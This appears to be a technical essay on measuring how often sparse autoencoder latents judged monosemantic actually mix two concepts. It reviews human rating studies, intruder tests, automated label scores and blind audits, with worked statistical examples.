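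A rater might answer "Maybe" after seeing two clear concepts, one vague concept, a clear concept with a few unexplained exceptions, or text in a language or field the rater doesn't know. Only the first of these describes a composite latent. Unless a rule ties "Maybe" to one of these cases, the share of "Maybe" answers includes both composite latents and latents that raters were unsure about.

The composite rate also depends on whether the denominator includes latents rated "Maybe". Suppose raters answer "Yes" for 60 latents, "Maybe" for 25 and "No" for 15. If only "Yes" counts as judged monosemantic, the rate is the share of those 60 latents that have a second concept. If "Maybe" counts too, the denominator is 85. The rate is then at least 25/85, or 29%, if every "Maybe" latent has a second concept, but it could be zero if none of them does.

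A workable rule would have the rater name the second concept and state how many of the examples fit it. The raters in both studies wrote short explanations, so someone could count the explanations that describe two concepts. That count would miss latents for which the rater wrote only the main concept.

An average rating also discards the distribution. A hundred latents that all get "Maybe" have the same average as fifty that get "Yes" and fifty that get "No". In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), machine learning researchers recruited from an online AI safety community rated latents' interpretability from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. That average could come from half-understood latents or from an even split between clear and uninterpretable ones. The raters scored each latent's semantic complexity separately. A rater who could describe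 a two-concept latent well might reasonably have given it high marks for both interpretability and complexity.

In the same ratings, latents that belonged to circuits (groups of latents that together explain how a model performs a task) averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. Someone who examines only latents that have already proved useful will get a better impression of a dictionary than someone who picks latents at random.

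In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors together judged whether each of 30 random latents per SAE had a clear explanation. They used the latent's 20 strongest examples, random weaker ones and its approximate effect on the next token. They left out latents that were active less than once in 100,000 inputs, and they expected errors in both directions. A sample of 30 gives an imprecise estimate. If 24 of the latents had a clear explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the whole SAE would run from about 61% to 92%. Because the two people rated together, there is also no record of how often they would have disagreed, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some signs in their own data that raters do differ.

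### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave raters a task with a right answer, whereas the studies described so far asked for an opinion. The rater sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the fifth, called the intruder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%. Raters don't have to put the latent's meaning into words, because Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating texts from others.

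They ranked each latent's activating examples by strength, divided them into deciles, and took all four activating texts in an item from the same decile. Each text is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted. The intruder text activates other latents but not the one under test, and a similar number of its tokens are highlighted at random. The latents came from SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

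The human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They did not know which decile an item came from, and they mixed items from different latents to limit how much they could remember between items. On 56 latents, they were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest examples. A third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points, the 65% average has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Scores for individual latents are much less certain because a person saw only about 10 to 20 items for each. With 15 items, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 24 points.

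Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic's language model, took the same test with 50 items per latent. Its scores ranked the latents in a similar order to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although people mostly did better than the model. In a smaller comparison, two people's scores on 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance, so a model needs to be fairly capable to substitute for a person.

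This is good evidence that a language model can replace people on this task, but not that the task detects composite latents. People's and models' scores will agree just as well if a second concept misleads both in the same way or misleads neither.

### When the second concept looks like the intruder

A latent might respond to Socrates in 80% of its examples and to Los Angeles in the other 20%, in every decile. An item contains four of these examples and one intruder, so the mix of Socrates and Los Angeles examples that the rater sees would vary by chance.

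In 41% of items, all four are about Socrates, so the intruder stands out and the rater can't tell that a second concept exists. In another 41%, three are about Socrates and one is about Los Angeles, so two texts look out of place. If the intruder is about Athens, the Los Angeles text will look like the intruder, and a rater who picks it is marked wrong even though that text shows that the latent is composite. The highlighting may help the rater choose correctly, since "Los Angeles" is a more natural thing to highlight than a few random words.

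In 15% of items, there are two texts on each subject. The intruder is then the only text that doesn't share a subject with another, so a careful rater finds it easily. That rater has also seen that the latent responds to two concepts, but the score records only a correct answer. The remaining 3% have three or four texts about Los Angeles, which reverses the roles of the two concepts.

The general calculation is short. Let m be the share of examples that belong to the second concept. The probability that exactly one of the four activating texts differs from the other three is

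$$P(\text{one odd text}) = 4m(1-m)^3 + 4m^3(1-m)$$

If the rater recognises both concepts and never mistakes the intruder for an example of either, they can go wrong only on items with one odd activating text, where that text and the intruder are both candidates. The table shows the expected accuracy if the rater guesses evenly between the two, and if the rater always wrongly picks the activating text.

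| Share of the second concept | Items with one odd activating text | Accuracy when guessing evenly | Accuracy when always mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 91% | 83% |
| 10% | 30% | 85% | 70% |
| 20% | 44% | 78% | 56% |
| 30% | 49% | 76% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

If raters guess evenly, a latent with two clear concepts has an expected accuracy of at least 75%, which is higher than the 65% average that Paulo and Belrose measured. The expected accuracy stays above 80% as long as the second concept supplies less than about 17% of the examples. Many of the one-third of latents that scored above 80% could therefore be composite.

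A low score is not a sign of a composite latent either. Two clear concepts cannot lower a careful rater's score to 30%, so a score that low suggests that the latent has many concepts, that it has none the rater can recognise, or that the rater found the task hard for some other reason. The test separates latents that make sense from latents that don't, and a composite latent with two sensible concepts usually counts as making sense.

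The calculation assumes that the two concepts are mixed in the same proportions at every activation strength. The four activating texts in an item come from the same decile, so if the strongest eight deciles are all about Socrates and the weakest two are all about Los Angeles, the four texts are always about the same concept. A perfect rater would then score 100%, even though the latent is composite by any definition.

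Paulo and Belrose ran a variant that could detect this. All five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength than the other four, and the rater has to find it. If a latent is simply on or off for one concept, texts from different deciles should look alike and accuracy should be close to 20%. With four texts from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B reached 51%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

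A difference between strong and weak examples can have several causes, though. A latent for anger might respond strongly to fury and weakly to irritation, and still have only one concept. In that case, Paulo and Belrose expected the test to be equally hard in both directions, but it was not. Given four weak texts and one strong one, the model found the strong one only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The weak examples may have so little in common that any of them can look like the odd one out. That would fit a latent with one clear concept and scattered weak, unrelated activations as well as it fits a latent with a second concept.

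*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the original test to a model that predicts protein structures, and counts a latent as interpretable if intruder accuracy is at least 50%. The study tested each of 141 latents in 24 to 54 trials, so a latent would reach this threshold by chance at most about one time in a thousand. Sixty-one of the latents met a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly above chance. Stating the rule in advance makes the result reproducible, unlike a bare "Maybe". But even the careless rater in the table's last column averages at least 50% on a two-concept latent, so the threshold does little to exclude composite latents.

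### Coherence, plausibility and prediction

Other human studies from 2025 and 2026 collected judgements about how similar a latent's examples are, or about its label. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the MonoSemanticity score. This score is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent. People compared the top images of two latents, and their answers agreed with the score 55.7% of the time when the latents' scores differed by less than 0.1. Agreement rose steadily as the difference grew, reaching 93.5% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9.

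The score evidently tracks what people see as similar, but a composite latent can still score higher than a latent for a single concept. With the similarities assumed earlier, a latent whose second concept supplies 5% of its examples scores 0.74, while a latent for one broad concept scores 0.5. Most people would probably also call the first latent's images more alike. To count concepts, they would have to divide the images into groups and decide whether a natural broader concept unites the groups. They don't have to do this when they are asked only which set is more alike.

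In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible an AI agent's interpretations of 40 latents were, without seeing the agent's own scores or each other's ratings. A rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. One researcher's verdicts matched the agent's on 38 latents and the other's on 37, and the researchers' ratings differed by at most one point for 92.5% of latents. The researchers and the agent therefore largely agreed about which interpretations were plausible. But a plausible interpretation can be incomplete, as "references to coffee" is for the latent that also responds to "coffin". A rater would have to look for the missing part to mark it down.

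*C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption, had three annotators repeat the language models' scoring task on 30 latents from Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, each annotator predicted whether each of 15 texts would activate it, making 450 predictions in total. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. If a second concept supplies 5% of a latent's activating examples, a test of 15 texts would miss it 46% of the time even if all the texts were activating ones, and more often if some were not. When the second concept does appear, a label that omits it leads to a wrong prediction and a slightly lower score, but a label that lists both concepts leads to a correct prediction, so a composite latent can score as well as a monosemantic one.

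## What automated explanation scores reveal and miss

Most labels get only an automated score from a language model (the scorer), never a human rating. The score measures how well a label predicts a latent's activations, so a label that lists two unrelated concepts can score perfectly. This limits the score's use as a first check when estimating the composite rate, even though researchers often take a high score as evidence that a latent is monosemantic.

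### Four ways to score a label

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation in 2023 to score labels for neurons. The scorer reads the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations over all tokens in all the texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

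Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token t, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and the bars denote averages. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the scorer has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale. The texts usually mix passages that activate the latent most strongly with random passages.

Predicting every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $18,700 by token-by-token simulation, or $3,600 with a cheaper variant. Detection, which asks an easier question, would cost $588. The scorer reads the label and a few whole texts with nothing marked, and decides which of them activate the latent. In a 2024 test, EleutherAI, the research group that developed this pipeline, used 50 active texts per latent, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. Because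 the two groups differ in size, the usual score is balanced accuracy, which gives them equal weight:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active texts accepted} + \text{share of inactive texts rejected}\big)$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Some benchmarks instead use plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, this way. Plain accuracy depends on the proportion of texts that activate the latent. If only one text in ten does, a label that misses a fifth of those texts but makes no other errors still scores 98%.

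Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer reads the label and texts with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI took 70 activating texts per latent, marked the active tokens in 50 of them and marked random inactive tokens in the other 20. The score is again balanced accuracy. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both fuzzing and detection because they catch different mistakes. For example, a label that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

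Purity scores measure how far the texts that activate a latent belong to one category. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating labels, combines purity with three other metrics and warns that methods relying on one metric often give misleading labels. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language, FADE uses a language model to rate how strongly each text matches the label, as 0, 1 or 2, and then leaves out the texts rated 1. This could hide a second concept that is loosely related to the first. If 80 texts get a 2, 15 get a 1 and 5 get a 0, the share of matching texts is 80% when the middle group counts as not matching, but 94% when it is left out.

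Image datasets often come with class names, so purity needs no scorer. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) finds the most common class among the images that activate latent j and calculates

$$\text{purity}_j = \frac{\text{activating images in the most common class}}{\text{all activating images}}$$

A weighted version of purity counts each image in proportion to its activation. *SPARC* (2025), which uses a similar measure, cautions that neither high nor low purity shows conclusively whether a latent is a perfect concept detector, because the dataset's labels are incomplete and may group images differently than the latents do. For example, a latent for dogs has low purity if the dataset's classes are breeds.

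### Scoring a latent for Socrates and Los Angeles

Suppose a latent responds to Socrates in 80% of its activating examples and to Los Angeles in the other 20%. A detection test uses 100 active texts in the same proportions and 100 inactive texts that mention neither, and the scorer applies each label correctly. Given the label "Socrates", it accepts 80 of the active texts and rejects all the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of ½(0.8 + 1) = 0.9. Given the label "Socrates or Los Angeles", it classifies every text correctly and the score is 1.0.

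Neither score shows that the latent is composite. A monosemantic latent also gets 1.0 if its label is accurate, and 0.9 if its label misses a fifth of its examples. For example, EleutherAI discusses a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If 80% of the examples contain "don't" and the label mentions only "don't", the score is 0.9, even though the label "*stop* after a negative contraction" would cover every example.

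The table compares the two latents under all four methods, given a perfect scorer and activations that are rare and equally strong. Purity here is the share of activating texts that fit the label.

| Method | Composite latent, labelled "Socrates" | Composite latent, labelled "Socrates or Los Angeles" | "Stop" latent, labelled "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
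| Detection | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Fuzzing | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Purity | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The first and last columns are identical, so combining the methods does not help distinguish the two latents. FADE's clarity metric, which tests whether a model can use the label to write text that activates the latent, would not help either, because text about Socrates activates the first latent and "don't stop" activates the other.

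Purity based on fixed classes has the advantage of not depending on the latent's label. If Socrates and Los Angeles are separate classes, the composite latent has a purity of 0.8 even if its label includes "or Los Angeles". But a noisy latent could also have a purity of 0.8, with the other 20% of its examples scattered across many unrelated classes. Someone still has to look at the examples outside the main class to tell whether a latent is composite or noisy.

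Simulation is even less sensitive if the second concept activates the latent weakly. If Socrates produces an activation of 10 and Los Angeles an activation of 2, the label "Socrates" scores above 0.99, because a correlation depends mostly on the large values. Detection and fuzzing have the opposite weakness, since they count weak and strong activations alike. For 80 synthetic latents, Zhang and Wang compared the correct label with one that swapped the conditions for high and middle activations. Detection-style and fuzzing-style scores were higher for the correct label on at most 22 latents. Their own method, DAME, has the scorer rank texts by activation strength, and its scores were higher for the correct label on all 80.

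Automated scores agree fairly well with people about how well a label fits. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 texts, from 1 for a label unrelated to the text to 4 for one that describes the activation. Labels with higher ratings tended to have higher automated scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the people were also judging fit, so a label that describes only part of a composite latent could still rate highly. If four in five of a latent's activating texts were about Socrates and the rest were about Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" would get a 4 for each Socrates text and a 1 for each of the others, an average of 3.4. The label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would get a 4 every time. Some ratings covered only five texts per label, and about a third of such samples would contain no text about Los Angeles.

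### Conveying concepts and counting them

Zhang and Wang turn this weakness into a general argument. They write the value of a label e for latent i as the improvement it brings over an uninformative prediction:

$$P_i(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z), y_i(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z), y_i(z))\big]$$

Here z is a test text, $y_i(z)$ is the latent's response to it, $p_e(z)$ is the scorer's prediction from the label e, $p_0(z)$ is the uninformative prediction, and s is higher for more accurate predictions. In the detection example, the uninformative prediction scores 0.5, so the label "Socrates" has a value of 0.4 and "Socrates or Los Angeles" has 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of concepts in e, so a latent that responds to five unrelated concepts can score as highly as a latent that responds to one, provided the label lists all five. Zhang and Wang conclude that the scores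 measure whether a latent's concepts can be conveyed in words, and that claims of monosemanticity based only on these scores are unsupported.

A latent can also represent a single concept that a label can't convey. Paulo and Belrose's intruder task allows for latents that people can recognise but not describe, and labels for such latents will score badly. A low score, like a high one, is therefore weak evidence about whether a latent is composite.

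The argument holds for any method that rewards prediction alone, but how much it matters depends on how often explainers write labels that list several concepts. Zhang and Wang limit their labels to one sentence of at most 15 words to discourage lists, but "Socrates, Los Angeles, tax law, baseball or yeast" has only eight. Some of the labels that Paulo and colleagues show for a random sentence are close to lists. One begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and has a detection score of 0.70 and a fuzzing score of 0.57. These low scores suggest that the explainer found no clear pattern, which is a different problem from a clear label that joins two concepts. A label like "Socrates or Los Angeles" would be harder to notice in a list of scores because it would be near the top.

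### Would a penalty for "or" help?

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores ignore the length of labels, and say they plan to take it into account because shorter labels are generally more useful. Adding a penalty for the word "or", to catch labels that offer alternatives, would penalise the wrong labels. One of their labels describes pronouns that refer to "people, animals or inanimate objects", which is a single grammatical category with a detection score of 0.90. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by writing "names such as Socrates and Los Angeles".

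A better penalty would count concepts. Suppose the score is balanced accuracy minus λ for each concept after the first, and the explainer picks the label with the highest score. If the second concept supplies a share m of the examples, naming it raises balanced accuracy by m/2, so the explainer names it only if λ is less than m/2. For Socrates and Los Angeles, m/2 is 0.1. The label "Socrates" scores 0.9 whatever λ is. The two-concept label scores 0.95 with λ = 0.05, so the explainer picks it. With λ = 0.15 it scores 0.85, so the explainer picks "Socrates" instead. The latent is still composite, but its label no longer mentions Los Angeles.

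A penalty also encourages broad labels. "Proper nouns" counts as one concept and covers every example of the Socrates and Los Angeles latent, but its detection score depends on the inactive texts. If half of them contain a proper noun, the score is ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75, which is lower than the score for "Socrates". If all of them mention some other person or place, it falls to 0.5. Fuzzing marks random tokens in its negative items. If only one in ten of those items has a proper noun marked, "proper nouns" scores 0.95, higher than "Socrates".

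EleutherAI also calls random inactive texts a weak signal for precision. It tried to find harder inactive texts by taking ones that activate latents with similar decoder directions, but this did not fully account for latents that are active together, so it put the results in an appendix. For a latent that combines Socrates and Los Angeles, texts about Plato and Paris would be harder tests, but someone has to suspect the second concept before choosing them.

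Reporting the concept count separately is more useful than subtracting a penalty for it from the score. A study could report the score of the best one-concept label, the score of the best two-concept label and the difference between them. For the Socrates and Los Angeles latent, the difference is 0.1. For most monosemantic latents with good labels, it should be close to zero. But it would also be 0.1 for the "stop" latent if "after *don't*" and "after *won't*" counted as two concepts. The difference can therefore identify candidate composite latents, but a person or model still has to decide whether a natural broader concept covers both parts.

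### Scoring items without reading the label

So far we have assumed that the scorer uses the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tests how well a simple rule can do without it. Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small and collected 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each run has 20 activating texts and 5 inactive ones, all with some tokens marked. The activating texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the latent's strongest activation is on the central, ninth token, because the pipeline cuts the text around that activation.

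Chen's rule is to answer "yes" if the centre token is marked and "no" otherwise. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which read the labels, had 0.838. Another rule, which uses only the number of marked tokens, reached 0.969, because inactive texts average 3.6 marks and activating texts average 1.9.

The 0.979 figure depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia stores the texts and the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in the inactive texts. If those positions were random, the centre rule would average 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The rule that counts marks does not depend on their positions, so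 the evidence that the test items reveal the answer is stronger than the evidence for any one figure.

The problem takes different forms elsewhere. In 27 newer runs for Gemma 2 2B, which use longer texts, the centre rule got only 0.552, but the counting rule got 0.981, against 0.794 for the scorers. The current version of EleutherAI's software always marks the same position in its inactive texts, and a rule that uses this reached 0.978. SAEBench's version of detection is immune to such rules because it marks nothing. OpenAI's simulation data for neurons list the five strongest texts first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 never saw this order, so the result concerns the data and is not evidence that GPT-4 took a shortcut.

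Chen gives an upper limit for any rule that reads only the marks:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}\big)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in how often any pattern of marks occurs in activating and inactive texts. If a pattern occurs in 98% of activating texts and 2% of inactive ones, TV is at least 0.96 and a rule based only on the marks can score 0.98. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. Drawing the marks for inactive texts from those of activating texts would therefore keep these rules at 0.5, though Chen has not built such a test set.

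Scorers may not use a shortcut that exists in the data, so Chen looked for items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The runs for the first 50 latents had only 16 such items per scorer. Eleven were activating texts with the centre token unmarked, and the three scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive texts with the centre token marked, and every scorer correctly rejected all five. A scorer that relied on the centre token would have got all 16 wrong, so there is no sign here that the scorers used the cue, but 16 items are too few to rule out a slight influence. Accepting 9 of 11, for example, is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 48% to 98%. Chen also leaves open whether the scorers used the number of marks, because their accuracy was somewhat higher on latents where the counting rule worked well.

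A scorer that took the shortcut of accepting any text whose centre token is marked would make composite latents even harder to detect. The centre token is usually marked whether the text is about Socrates or Los Angeles, so the scorer would accept the texts about Los Angeles under the label "Socrates". The score would rise from 0.9 to nearly 1.0, removing even the small penalty that an incomplete label should receive.

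Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label, and repeating the test with labels shuffled between latents. At least one scorer passes both checks. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 for 49 latents on texts cut at random positions, and 0.013 with shuffled labels. Such a result shows that the labels carry information about the latents, but not that they are complete, since the label "Socrates" would also do far better than a random label on a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles.

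### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues checked what a high average score implies about a whole dictionary (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a control, the researchers also replaced the trained model's input vectors with fresh random noise at every token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

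For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The scores were most similar in the larger models, and in the smallest ones the random versions scored noticeably lower.

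Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed between the trained and random models. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over distinct tokens, with zero meaning that a single token received all of it. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as would happen if later layers represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this, so many of their latents responded to just one or a few tokens. A random network can produce such latents because it preserves the information in its input. Multiplying the token vectors by a random matrix changes their directions, but each token still has its own direction for the SAE to find.

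These scores may still be correct. If a latent is active only on the token "coffee", the label "the word *coffee*" fits and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may faithfully describe the simple structure that a random network preserves. They find that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that this fits their own results, since the gap was also larger in their small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure about chess from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that concepts in text are mostly rare and tied to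 particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Both replies are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. Heap and colleagues also studied only one family of models and one explainer, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

The result matters for the composite rate because dictionaries with similar scores can contain very different kinds of latent. A dictionary full of single-token latents could have a very low composite rate if word forms count as concepts and a much higher one under the sense test, though its average score would be the same. Entropy does not reliably identify composite latents either, because a composite can have lower entropy than a latent for one concept. If each name were one token, the Socrates and Los Angeles latent would have an entropy of 0.72 bits, while a latent for coffee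 that responded equally to "coffee", "espresso", "latte" and "mocha" would have 2 bits.

### A score threshold as a first check

A threshold is still a useful way to decide which latents to examine. It is cheap and reproducible, and it removes latents whose labels predict almost nothing. How many composite latents it removes depends on their labels. If the label names both concepts, a perfect scorer gives it 1.0 and no threshold removes it. If the label names only the main concept and the second supplies a share m of the examples, balanced accuracy is 1 − m/2, and the latent fails only if m is large enough:

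| Minimum balanced accuracy | Share of the second concept needed to fail |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Never fails |
| 0.80 | More than 40% |
| 0.90 | More than 20% |
| 0.95 | More than 10% |
| 0.975 | More than 5% |

The main concept of a two-concept latent supplies at least half the examples, so a perfect scorer gives a label for that concept at least 0.75. Raising the threshold catches smaller second concepts, but real scorers also make mistakes on monosemantic latents. The stored scores in Chen's sample average 0.838, so a threshold of 0.95 would probably reject most of those latents, whether or not they are composite.

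Suppose, more realistically, that a scorer accepts 85% of the texts that fit a label and 5% of those that don't. A monosemantic latent with an accurate label then has an expected score of 0.90, and the Socrates and Los Angeles latent, labelled "Socrates", has 0.82. With EleutherAI's 50 active and 20 inactive texts, a score near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.035, which is usually small enough to tell the two latents apart. With 20 active and 5 inactive texts, as in Neuronpedia's runs, the standard error is about 0.063, which is often too large. If Los Angeles supplied only 5% of the examples, the composite latent's expected score would be 0.88, too close to 0.90 for either test to distinguish. These figures also assume that every monosemantic latent has an accurate label. In practice, label quality varies, so the scores of monosemantic and composite latents overlap more.

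Suppose that we apply a threshold of 0.9 with a perfect scorer to the earlier dictionary of 700 monosemantic and 300 composite latents, and that it rejects 70 of the monosemantic latents because their labels are poor. Of the composite latents, 100 have labels that name both concepts, 100 have labels that omit a second concept found in more than 20% of the examples, and 100 have labels that omit a less frequent one. The threshold rejects only the 100 with a frequent omitted concept, so the composite rate falls from 30% in the full dictionary to 24% (200 of 830) among the latents that pass.

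A reader who checked the labels that pass and noticed every one with two unrelated concepts would remove another 100 latents, leaving a composite rate of 100/730, or 14%. The definition of "judged monosemantic" should therefore require a label that names one concept as well as a minimum score, and a study should state which score it used and how many active and inactive texts it was calculated from. The remaining 100 composite latents have labels that name one concept and scores of at least 0.9, so finding them requires going back to the activating examples.

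## Re-examining latents that already have a label

In a blind audit, the reader sees a latent's activating examples but not its label. A reader who is given the label "references to coffee" and asked whether the examples match it is likely to look for coffee and treat "coffin" as noise. Estimating the composite rate also requires sampling the right latents and judging them all by the same rule.

### How to run a blind audit

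An audit starts from a list of latents that have passed a stated first check, such as a minimum score and a label that names one concept. The researchers freeze the list and the labels before re-examining any latents, because correcting labels along the way would remove the errors they want to count. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. In its procedure, a language model labels a group of examples, then sees the same examples with the label and decides whether to keep the label, replace it or reject the group. This is ordinary quality control, which can improve the labels but is not a blind audit.

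The researchers then draw latents at random from the list, because a selected sample can misrepresent the rate across all labels. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) attributes 43.5% of the cases in its error analysis to poor automatic labels, but the analysis covers only cases where a trained explainer's description did not match the existing automatic label. The share of all labels that are poor could be far lower. The random sample also has to be large enough. If the true rate were 19%, an audit of 100 latents would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 240 latents.

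The auditors see the activating examples but neither the label nor its score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a useful precaution, though its concepts are not SAE latents. Annotators rated several candidate names for each concept from 1 to 5, based on words associated with it. They did not know that some names came from a language model, some from other people and some from similar but different concepts. They rated the names from different concepts much lower, so they evidently paid attention to the words. An audit could include a similar test by mixing the activating examples of two unrelated latents and checking whether the auditors notice. Such planted cases would also help measure the auditors' error rates.

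Auditors use a written rule to decide which latents count as composite. For example, a latent might count if at least three of its 40 examples fit one concept, at least three others fit a second, and no concept on an agreed list covers both. The rule must also specify whether a word form counts as a concept. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a latent's strongest examples share a word form and, if they do, testing whether the latent distinguishes the word's senses. Auditors could put latents like the one for "cookies" in a separate category, so that readers can choose whether to count them as composite.

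Two auditors judge each latent separately without seeing its label, and a third person, who hasn't seen the label either, settles their disagreements. The researchers keep the auditors' original verdicts, because the settled ones don't show how often the auditors disagreed. They compare the verdicts with the labels only at the end.

### No study reports the composite rate

No published study appears to have run such an audit or reported how many latents judged monosemantic were later found to be composite. The available evidence is all indirect. Intruder tests, for instance, hide the label but measure the number of correct answers rather than the number of concepts a latent represents.

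Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closest in *SAEVerbalizer*. They needed reliable labels to train a model that describes a latent from its direction alone, so they first checked the labels on Neuronpedia. They inspected 200 random latents from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 262,000 latents, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 (77.5%), the strongest examples were too varied to show a coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

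The share without a coherent pattern has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 83%. It isn't a composite rate, because the 155 latents include both latents with several clear concepts and latents with none, and nobody had first judged the 200 labelled latents monosemantic. Suppose that 55 of the 155 had two clear concepts and 100 had no pattern. Composite latents would then make up 28% (55/200) of all the labelled latents, but 55% (55/100) of those left after a first check removed the 100 without a pattern. The composite share could also be higher than 77.5%, since some of the 45 coherent latents could have a second concept among their weaker examples. Meng and colleagues give no written rule for this inspection and don't say whether the inspectors read the labels first.

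They then used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to select good labels. Unlike the scores discussed earlier, this filter penalises a label that lists unrelated meanings, even if every example matches one of them. To qualify for training, a latent must score at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of its examples and the specificity of its label, and the label must match at least seven of its eight strongest examples. Passing this filter is a reasonable definition of "judged monosemantic", but a composite latent can still pass, because if a second concept supplied 20% of the strongest examples, at most one of the eight would come from that concept about half the time.

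Meng and colleagues inspected 50 random latents that had passed the filter. This is the right kind of sample for estimating the composite rate, but the result is hard to use because they give no count, only that the examples were "generally coherent" and the labels consistent with them. That description could fit a sample with no composite latents or one with three. If there were none, the rate among latents that pass would probably be below about 6%. If there were three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 17%.

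He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, re-examined labelled latents in a properly blind check, but did not draw the latents at random. Their SAE breaks down the unembedding matrix, the table of vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token, so each latent has a list of tokens instead of the usual list of texts. One latent's top tokens include "beetle", "bug" and "buggy", which mix insects with software. They audited the labels of latents shown in their figures, then had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the same latents from their top 20 tokens, without the labels or the claims that the figures supported.

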